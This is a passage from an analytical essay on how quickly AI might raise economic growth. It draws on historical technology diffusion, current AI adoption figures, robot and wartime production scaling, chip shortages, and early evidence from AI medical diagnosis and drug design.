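| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity in the United States | 1899–1919 | 0.40 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications in the United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam hardly affected British productivity for another sixty years. It added 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which comes to less than 1% over seventy years. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and many mills did better with a waterwheel. The larger gains came with railways, steamships and efficient high-pressure engines. In an earlier study, Crafts put steam's peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

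Electricity was quicker, but not by as much as its advantages might suggest. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machines. Paul David, another economic historian, explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Owners had to crowd the machines around the shafts, often on several floors, and all the shafts and belts turned even when only one machine was working. The first owners to buy electric motors often put one where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some fuel but little else.

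The larger gain came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. To do this properly they needed a new factory, and few wanted to abandon an old one that still made money. It took until around 1920 for motors to supply about half of factory power. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the decade before, and David found that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for roughly half of the increase.

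A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, meetings and approvals is a bit like the factory owner who kept the belts. But a company can change its software and office routines without waiting for a building to wear out, so reorganising around AI could take less time than rebuilding America's factories did.

The gains from computers were also slow to arrive. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts's figures suggest that computers were already adding to productivity by then, though other problems in the economy hid it. Their contribution doubled after 1995, as companies reorganised shops, warehouses and offices around them. Coyle estimates that the internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, bringing the total to around 5% a year. The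 boost faded after about a decade.

The wait between a new technology and its large gains has been getting shorter. Large gains began roughly 60 years after Watt's patent, 37 years after Edison's power station and 24 years after the first microprocessor in 1971. If AI took 20 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its large gains would begin in the early 2040s, which fits Narayanan's forecast. But there are only three cases, and the starting dates are debatable. Someone who counted from the start of AI research in the 1950s could argue that the wait is nearly over.

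The size of the gains is a bigger problem for the optimists. None of these technologies added more than 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, even at its peak, while Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing countries has growth of 20%. AI could still be an exception because it may eventually do most cognitive work, whereas steam engines replaced muscle and early computers replaced clerks doing arithmetic.

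### Late arrival and light use

Most countries also had to wait for technologies to arrive from abroad. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived sooner. They estimated that differences in adoption explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

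In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri separated the adoption lag, which is how long a country waits for a technology, from the intensity of use, which is how much of it the country then uses. Two countries might both get their first tractors in 1950. If one ends up with a tractor on every farm and the other with a tractor on every hundredth farm, their adoption lags are the same, but the second gains far less.

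Comin and Mestieri found that, over two centuries, poor countries moved closer to rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how heavily they used them. Late adoption explained a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and lighter use explained the growing gap in the twentieth. The early arrival of AI in a poor country is therefore only weak evidence that the country will catch up.

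Mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa much faster than the historical average. According to World Bank figures, the region had about 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000, about 44 in 2010 and more than 80 in 2020. The share of people with a phone is lower because some have several subscriptions, but it still grew quickly.

Several things allowed mobile phones to spread. A single mast could serve thousands of people, so operators didn't have to run a wire to every house. Most people had no landline, so even a basic mobile phone was a huge improvement. Many governments let private companies compete with the state telephone monopoly. Customers could buy a cheap or second-hand handset and prepay for calls a few minutes at a time, and they could use the phone without redesigning their workplaces.

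Mobile phones benefited people in sub-Saharan Africa. The economist Jenny Aker found that mobile coverage reduced differences in grain prices between markets in Niger by 10 to 16%, because traders could phone ahead to compare prices. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone that started in Kenya in 2007, had lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. These are good results for a cheap technology, but they did not make the region rich. In the early 2020s, only about a quarter of people there used the internet on a phone, even though most lived within reach of a signal.

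AI has some of the same advantages, because many people can use it on a phone they already own. But Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it, such as electricity, an internet connection and computing. Language is another barrier. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict.

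### How quickly AI is spreading

Microsoft publishes the broadest figures, which estimate the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during a given period. Someone who asks a chatbot one question therefore counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day. Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

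| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North (richer countries) | 22.9% | 24.7% | 28.8% |
| Global South (poorer countries) | 13.1% | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| Gap between North and South, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes the gap between the North and South as widening, and in percentage points it is. Relative to where each group started, though, adoption grew at nearly the same rate over the whole period, by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the South is falling behind only slowly.

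If AI use kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, half of working-age people in the North would use it after about four more years, and half of those in the South after about twelve. These are only rough estimates, because new technologies rarely spread at a steady rate.

Individual countries differ much more than these averages do. In the second quarter of 2026, the rate was over 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore. South Korea rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in three months. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) suggests that growth is faster in Asia partly because AI has become better at Asian languages. Thailand reached 13.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States rose from 31.3% to 33.0% but stayed in 21st place, even though many of the leading models are developed there, which shows that a country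 can lead in inventing AI without leading in its use.

Surveys give higher numbers than Microsoft's estimate, which is based on data from devices. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said in May 2026 that they used generative AI at work or in their personal lives, nearly twice Microsoft's figure. Because the methods differ, it makes sense to compare each measure only with its own earlier results, and both are rising.

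By number of users, AI is spreading unusually fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that anyone can open a free chatbot, whereas the first buyers of personal computers paid a lot and then used them for hours. They also note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to gain the next 100 million.

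How heavily people use AI fits their view better. In August 2024, when about 40% of American adults used generative AI, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If it made those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.125 to 0.875%. The usage figures are more than two years old, and the share of hours is probably higher now.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business, such as marketing or IT, between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60%. But 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer parts of the business, so only about 8% of all firms used it in more than three.

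AI use at work has become more frequent since then. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that the number of daily users of Copilot, its AI assistant, had grown more than fivefold, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026). But employees can use an assistant every day without their company changing how it works.

The *AI Index Report* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. That is roughly half a percent of the country's GDP, which is substantial for a new product but far from a transformation of the economy. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

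### Could AI shorten the delay?

Factory owners who installed electric motors had to work out for themselves where to put the machines. AI might be able to plan a company's reorganisation, or make much of it unnecessary. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies made companies adapt the job to the machine. When a company hires a remote worker, it provides an account, some instructions and a manager without redesigning the business. If companies could take on AI in the same way, they could also copy it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that Google might one day run a million copies of the AI equivalents of its star engineers, with all their judgement and unwritten knowledge.

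The blogger theahura (2026) goes further in *AI is not a normal technology* and sees no reason why AI could not do any particular thing that people do, including managing other AI systems. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing the work and then train AI on the recordings. This may well be possible for many jobs, but employers would still have to organise the recording, and AI would have to become reliable enough for them to stop checking it.

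The best evidence so far for AI as a hired worker comes from software, but Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, installing and maintaining it. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, an engineer would finish projects 1.5 times as fast. AI could speed up projects further by taking over some of the other two-thirds, and Narayanan offers little proof that it can't. But among the American firms that used AI, 66% used it to help with tasks people were already doing. An AI worker would also face legal barriers that a human wouldn't, such as the bans on AI legal advice that Kapoor and colleagues mention.

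*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI's ability to improve itself does not make organisations adopt it any faster. The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms drive out old ones. Competition of this kind may speed up adoption even if some old companies don't change, because faster companies can take their customers.

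Competition has spread better methods through an industry before. In 2002, Bradford Johnson of the consultancy McKinsey described how the retailer Walmart used computers and large stores to sell more per employee. In 1987 Walmart had 9% of its market and was about 40% more productive than its competitors. By 1995 its share had risen to 27%. The competitors then copied many of its methods, and their productivity rose by 28% in four years. The whole process took more than a decade, partly because Walmart had to build the stores. A company that sells only software or advice could expand much faster.

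Competition is much weaker in the industries on Dourado's list. Nobody can start a rival planning office, and residents of a city with bad water can't easily switch to another supplier. Hospitals and schools do compete in some countries, but governments license them and pay many of their bills. Competition is therefore likely to speed up AI adoption in retail, finance and software long before it does in housing or public services.

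The last reply accepts the delay but denies that it matters much in the long run. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. A technology can start slowly and still end up having much larger effects than any before it. For example, an observer in 1830 who judged steam by its first sixty years would have missed almost everything it did.

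Narayanan would agree with much of this, since he compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and expects society to get the benefits eventually. The disagreement is about how long that will take, which makes a large difference to growth. Suppose AI eventually makes an economy five times as large. Growth would average about 17% a year if that took ten years and about 4% if it took forty. In the slower case, someone who is 60 when the change begins may not live to see the end of it.

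## How fast factories can grow: robots, wartime output and chips

The four positions imply very different levels of output in the first five years after a large jump in AI's abilities.

| Position | Forecast | Output after five years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid abundance | Amodei gives no figure and counts building hardware among the slow steps | Not stated |
| Robots remove the manufacturing limit | Davidson and Hadshar: AI directing human workers raises output tenfold within a few years | About 10 times |
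| | Binder: electricity doubles in four years and again in the next two | Nearly 3 times |
| Tasks left to humans hold growth back | Moll and Imas: growth of 4 to 5% a year | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| Adoption and institutions set the pace | Growth stays near 2% a year at first | 1.1 times |

The figures are only roughly comparable because Binder measures electricity, while Moll and Imas forecast the whole economy, which is mostly services. The last row is an inference from Narayanan's view that the benefits will take a couple of decades. But the gap between 1.1 times and 10 times is so wide that evidence from robot makers, wartime factories and chip plants can narrow it.

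### Robots built today

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), Epoch AI researchers Denain and Rivière estimated how fast companies could build robots if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs. They started from what companies already make.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
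| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but that trend is the least reliable. Going from 500 robots to 1,000 is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are a better guide, because companies buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90% and sell basic models for about $1,600.

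Denain and Rivière then looked at how fast output of other products grew when demand suddenly jumped, mostly in wars. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Output of quadruped robots now multiplies by about 2.3 a year. A similar jump in demand would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double about every five to seven months.

They imagined demand for humanoid robots jumping at the end of 2027, when companies are making about 200,000 a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They lowered that estimate after checking what factories and parts suppliers could manage.

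### Factories and gears

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid factory in China could take 6 to 9 months if cost were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an old one is quicker. Ford, for example, switched a large plant in Louisville to electric cars in 8 to 10 months.

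Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. They base the floor space on RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory, which they assume could make 6,000 a year, or 60% of its target. That output per square foot is similar to a car factory's, so the assumption is reasonable, but RoboFab now makes at most 500 humanoids a year.

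The staffing estimate may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and at that density the 20 giant plants would need nearly 800,000 workers. That many workers could still be found worldwide, so a shortage of factory staff is unlikely to limit robot production.

Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of one type, the planetary reducer, each year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six:

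3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, another type, set the same limit. This limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025, but it assumes nobody else buys reducers. If companies solved this shortage, they would run short of torque sensors and precision position sensors at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and of motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful.

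Tesla's aim of making about a million Optimus robots a year by the end of 2027 looks very ambitious. With the design that Denain and Rivière assume, it would need twice as many planetary reducers as the whole world makes. Tesla could use a different design or make its own reducers. But Denain and Rivière also report that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand, and that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers a robot needs.

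Suppliers can expand, however. Reducers must be accurate to micrometres, whereas chips must be accurate to nanometres, and gear makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. If demand soared, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times. Their final estimates of yearly output at the end of 2030, three years after the jump in demand, are:

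| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million, at most about 20 million | Not stated |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The estimates leave out robots that help build other robots and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything. Denain and Rivière think robots building robots would eventually become crucial, but only after companies had deployed many capable ones. The study is therefore a good guide to how slowly Binder's economy might start, but not to how fast it could grow once it was full of robots. A very capable AI might also do better than human managers, for example by designing a humanoid that needs fewer reducers.

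Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is much more optimistic. He suggests that companies could make a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing factories, mainly car plants, because the robots would need about as much material as the cars do now. He expects mass production to cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to under $10,000. This assumes a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Todd uses 20%, so ten doublings would reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level.

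The cost estimate is reasonable if production grows that much, but the comparison with cars leaves out the specialised parts. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times what the world makes now. Car companies know how to make gears and could help, but they would first have to build and equip the production lines.

### How much manual work could the robots do?

Denain and Rivière say only that billions of people do physical work. Suppose that two billion do, that each robot runs day and night and replaces three of them, and that no robot wears out. Suppose also that yearly output grows at a steady rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027. Then

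robots built = (yearly output at the end − yearly output at the start) ÷ g

where g is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two outputs, divided by the number of years.

| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Built by the end of 2030 | Share of the world's manual work | Built by the end of 2032 at the same growth rate | Share of the world's manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3.1 million | 0.5% | 20 million | 3% |
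| 10 million | 7.5 million | 1.1% | 104 million | 16% |

Even if the more optimistic estimate is right, humanoids could do only about 1% of the world's manual work three years after the jump in demand. The share could reach 16% two years later, but only if output kept multiplying by about 3.7 each year. Factories would then be making 136 million humanoids a year and using about 270 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes today. If output instead stayed at 10 million a year after 2030, the share would be about 4% at the end of 2032.

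All the shares would fall by two-thirds if each robot replaced one person instead of three. Robot arms, wheeled robots and other machines would raise them, since many tasks don't need a humanoid. The robots would not spread evenly either. If a rich country with 50 million manual workers bought all 7.5 million humanoids in the second row, they could do 45% of its manual work by the end of 2030. An industrial explosion could therefore begin in one country long before robots made much difference worldwide.

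### American factories in the Second World War

Denain and Rivière's historical cases show how fast production has grown when governments wanted something badly.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
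| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

These are averages, and growth was much faster at the start than at the end. WW2 Weapons' *U.S. arms production* gives American output of tanks and self-propelled guns as 331 in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Output multiplied by about 12, then 6, then 1.2. The geometric mean of the three is 4.47, the figure in the table.

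Synthetic rubber followed the same pattern. According to PSLC, a website about polymers, American factories made 3,721 tons of the main type in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Output grew by a factor of 49 in the first year, 3.7 in the second and 1.1 in the third.

Growth slowed partly because the government was getting what it had asked for, so these figures don't prove that factories had reached a physical limit. But they are a reason to distrust any forecast that applies a tiny industry's growth rate to a large one. That includes forecasts for humanoid robots, which are now at about the stage that tanks had reached in 1940.

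Aircraft production kept growing for longer. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* reports that American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, so output doubled about every nine months for five years. If humanoid output grew at that pace from 16,000 in 2025, it would reach about 1.7 million in 2030, close to the lower end of what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable.

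### What made the speed possible

The United States already had the world's largest car industry, with engineers who understood mass production. In August 1940 the Army agreed that Chrysler would run a new tank plant, the Detroit Arsenal, which opened in April 1941. According to Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy*, the plant delivered its 2,000th tank a year later, and its 5,000 workers made 907 in December 1942.

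The rubber programme also did best where it could use an existing industry. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97% of America's natural rubber. To make a substitute, factories needed butadiene, a gas they could produce from petroleum or alcohol. The economic historian Alexander Field describes in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025) how the government ordered whiskey distillers to use 60% of their capacity for industrial alcohol. The three big alcohol-based plants opened in 1943, while the three largest petroleum-based ones started in 1944. By the end of June 1944, the alcohol plants had supplied about three-quarters of the butadiene.

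These plants were built quickly. At Institute, West Virginia, the first butadiene unit started less than ten months after construction began. The West Virginia Encyclopedia records that nearly 7,000 men worked there at the peak, in 12-hour shifts, seven days a week. Robots could presumably keep up that pace without exhausting workers, but they would still have to wait for other factories to supply boilers, pumps and valves.

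Government orders mattered as much as factories, because companies knew they had a buyer for what they made. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls British and French demand the most important early stimulus to the American aircraft industry. The US government later paid for most of the new aircraft plants, since few companies or banks would risk money on factories that might stand empty after the war.

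The government also stopped people from buying some of the goods that competed with weapons. Webb, writing for Warfare History Network, says the War Production Board could ban products it considered nonessential and force companies to convert their plants. To save tyres, the Rubber Survey Committee recommended petrol rationing, a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit and an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year per car. The government imposed the rationing and the speed limit in 1942.

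Gropman (1996) points out in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that total consumer spending in the United States still rose during the war, which happened in no other country that was fighting. The country could make more weapons and more consumer goods because it had so much unused capacity, including about five million people who were still unemployed at the end of 1941. A modern economy with nearly full employment would not have that reserve of workers, unless AI put large numbers of office workers out of work.

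Forecasts of economic growth are best compared with the growth of the whole wartime economy. US warplane output grew about a hundredfold between 1939 and 1944, but by Gropman's figures industrial output only tripled and gross national product rose by 52%, or less than 9% a year. Tripling in five years means doubling in a little over three, so Binder's first doubling of electricity output in four years is not absurdly fast. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold rise would be far beyond the growth in industrial output or gross national product that the United States achieved, even with guaranteed orders, idle workers and bans on competing goods.

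AI might help with some of the problems that slowed wartime production. When Ford began making the B-24 bomber, its engineers had to redo all the existing drawings because they were incomplete and inconsistent. AI could probably do such work in days. It could also train new staff. Field argues that productivity in American manufacturing fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because companies had little experience with the goods they were making. But Ford also had to build special tools and learn how to use them on the factory floor, and its B-24 plant produced almost nothing in its first two years.

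Better decisions might have saved even more time. Officials and oil companies had a plan for synthetic rubber by November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, cancelled it in February 1941 because he thought the plants were too expensive. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant. Field calculates that stockpiling natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million, compared with more than $2 billion for building and running the synthetic plants. AI could have made that calculation, but so could people at the time, many of whom had warned that Japan might cut off the supply.

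### The Manhattan Project

Physicists spent only a small part of the money that went into the American atomic bomb project. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the project's costs through the end of 1945.

| Part of the project | Cost in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, which made plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
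| Los Alamos, which designed the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |

The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80% of the project's money went on plants to make uranium and plutonium. He suggests that the project was more about industrial production than scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Germany's scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to a bomb because it never built the industry.

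If AI had done all the work of Los Alamos and the other research for free, the Manhattan Project would have cost about 8% less. But more knowledge could have saved more than that, because the Army built several kinds of plant at once without knowing which would work. Each of the two largest uranium plants cost about a quarter of the total budget, so advice that made one of them unnecessary would have saved about three times as much as free research. Intelligence may therefore be most valuable in manufacturing when it helps people avoid building factories they don't need. Costs are also only a rough guide to how long the work took, and the plants would have been useless without the physics.

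### The memory chip shortage

AI's own supply chain is a current test of how fast factories can grow. Data centres need huge numbers of memory chips, and in 2026 there were not enough for everyone. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements take up about half of the world's memory capacity (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). Phone and computer makers have to compete for the rest.

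Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) and 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026) give IDC's December forecasts. The 2025 column below is calculated backwards from the percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Total spent on phones | $577 billion | $639 billion | $650 billion |
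| Personal computers shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

If IDC is right, people will spend about 13% more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 and buy a quarter fewer of them. The rise in the average price overstates how much more any particular phone will cost, because manufacturers are dropping their cheapest models, but that hurts people who can only afford a cheap one. Computer prices rose by about 20% in the first three quarters of 2026, and IDC expects another rise of nearly 16% in 2027. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that IDC expects only a slight recovery in 2028.

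Memory makers can't add capacity quickly, because a chip plant takes much longer to build than a car factory. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, for example, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. That plant makes processors, but memory plants need similar clean rooms and precision machines. IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease until late 2028 (Hunt 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

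The shortage fits Binder's prediction that investors would at first outbid households and make physical goods more expensive. It also affects robots, which need memory chips in their bodies and in the data centres that train them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why the growth of AI itself might depart from its trend.

The chip shortage is weaker evidence about what would happen after a large jump in AI's abilities, because people still build and run the chip plants. A company may also reasonably hesitate to spend billions on a plant that could open after the boom has ended. Robots would not remove that fear, though a government guarantee like those of the 1940s might. The shortage does show that very high demand and very capable AI software have not been enough to produce more chips within a year or two.

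### What would settle the question

Humanoid robot output is the easiest indicator to track. If it kept doubling every six months, companies would make about 64,000 robots in 2026, 256,000 in 2027 and a million in 2028. If output still doubled in less than a year after passing a million robots a year, that would be strong evidence for the optimists, provided that factories and warehouses were buying the robots and reordering them. Sales to theme parks would be weak evidence. If growth slowed to a doubling every few years, as it did for robotic arms, the robots would probably not be useful enough to change the economy soon.

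Reducer production would be an earlier sign, because suppliers have to expand before robot makers can. Output of about 6 million planetary reducers in 2028 would match Denain and Rivière's cautious forecast. About 30 million would mean manufacturers were preparing for a much larger market.

We could tell from construction sites whether robots can build more than other robots. A large Tesla factory takes about 2,000 people to build, and the quickest took eight months to start trial production. If a few hundred people built a similar factory, or if it took only three or four months, that would suggest that builders were no longer the bottleneck. Building a chip plant in well under two years would be just as significant.

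Even a robot factory with no human staff could depend on thousands of people at its suppliers, so the number of workers in the whole supply chain matters more than the number in the final plant. If the total workforce shrank while output kept doubling, Binder's central assumption would be coming true. National statistics would later show industrial output growing faster than the 25% a year that the United States averaged between 1939 and 1944.

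## Medicine: from discovery to treatment

Some medical care consists of information, such as a diagnosis, a second opinion or advice on a dose. Once an AI system can provide this, serving another million patients takes little more than extra computers. But someone has to make every dose of a vaccine, perform every hip replacement and provide every night of nursing. AI could therefore make diagnosis cheap and plentiful well before it does the same for drugs.

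### Diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) describes the system as several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors. Each simulated case begins with a little information about a patient, and the system has to ask questions, order tests and decide when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. This is harder than answering an exam question that supplies all the relevant facts, and closer to what doctors do.

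Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group closer to the everyday work of an emergency department. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

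Most of MAI-DxO's diagnostic ability comes from the general-purpose models it runs on. The Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) gives scores on the difficult cases for models working alone and as part of the system.

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
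| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the emergency cases either way, so a hospital with access to a leading model may already have most of this diagnostic skill without buying anything from Microsoft.

The comparison favors the AI because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a real patient with such a puzzling illness would normally see specialists. The journal chooses cases in which something unusual is wrong, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) warns that results from simulated cases do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

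There is less evidence from real patients, but it supports the same conclusion. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of patients an emergency department had already treated. In one case the model correctly identified a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the likely cause of the patient's symptoms. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly so in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. But the model relied on notes that hospital staff had written after examining the patients, and its answers did not affect anyone's treatment.

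Google has since tested its own system, AMIE, in real urgent-care visits while doctors supervised the conversations. Microsoft plans a larger study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Patients will get their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its advice with the doctors'.

Even diagnosis depends on physical equipment. The benchmark priced each case, and by Сизов's figures, diagnosing a difficult one with GPT-5 alone cost about $8,400. MAI-DxO cut that by roughly $3,000, but the remaining cost was still more than $5,000 a case, mostly for tests that need scanners, laboratories and people to take samples. A village clinic with a phone but no scanner would get a less accurate diagnosis from the same AI, though that would still be a great improvement for someone who would otherwise see no doctor.

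The law limits the next step, because in most places only a licensed person can prescribe. Some governments are starting to change that. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews certain routine prescriptions, though patients still need a pharmacy that has the drug.

### AI-designed drugs so far

The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the researchers, describes the resulting trial as the first of an AI-designed drug aimed at a target that AI had also identified. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, a step that commonly takes several years.

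BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* describes the phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients at 22 sites in China took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received which treatment. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

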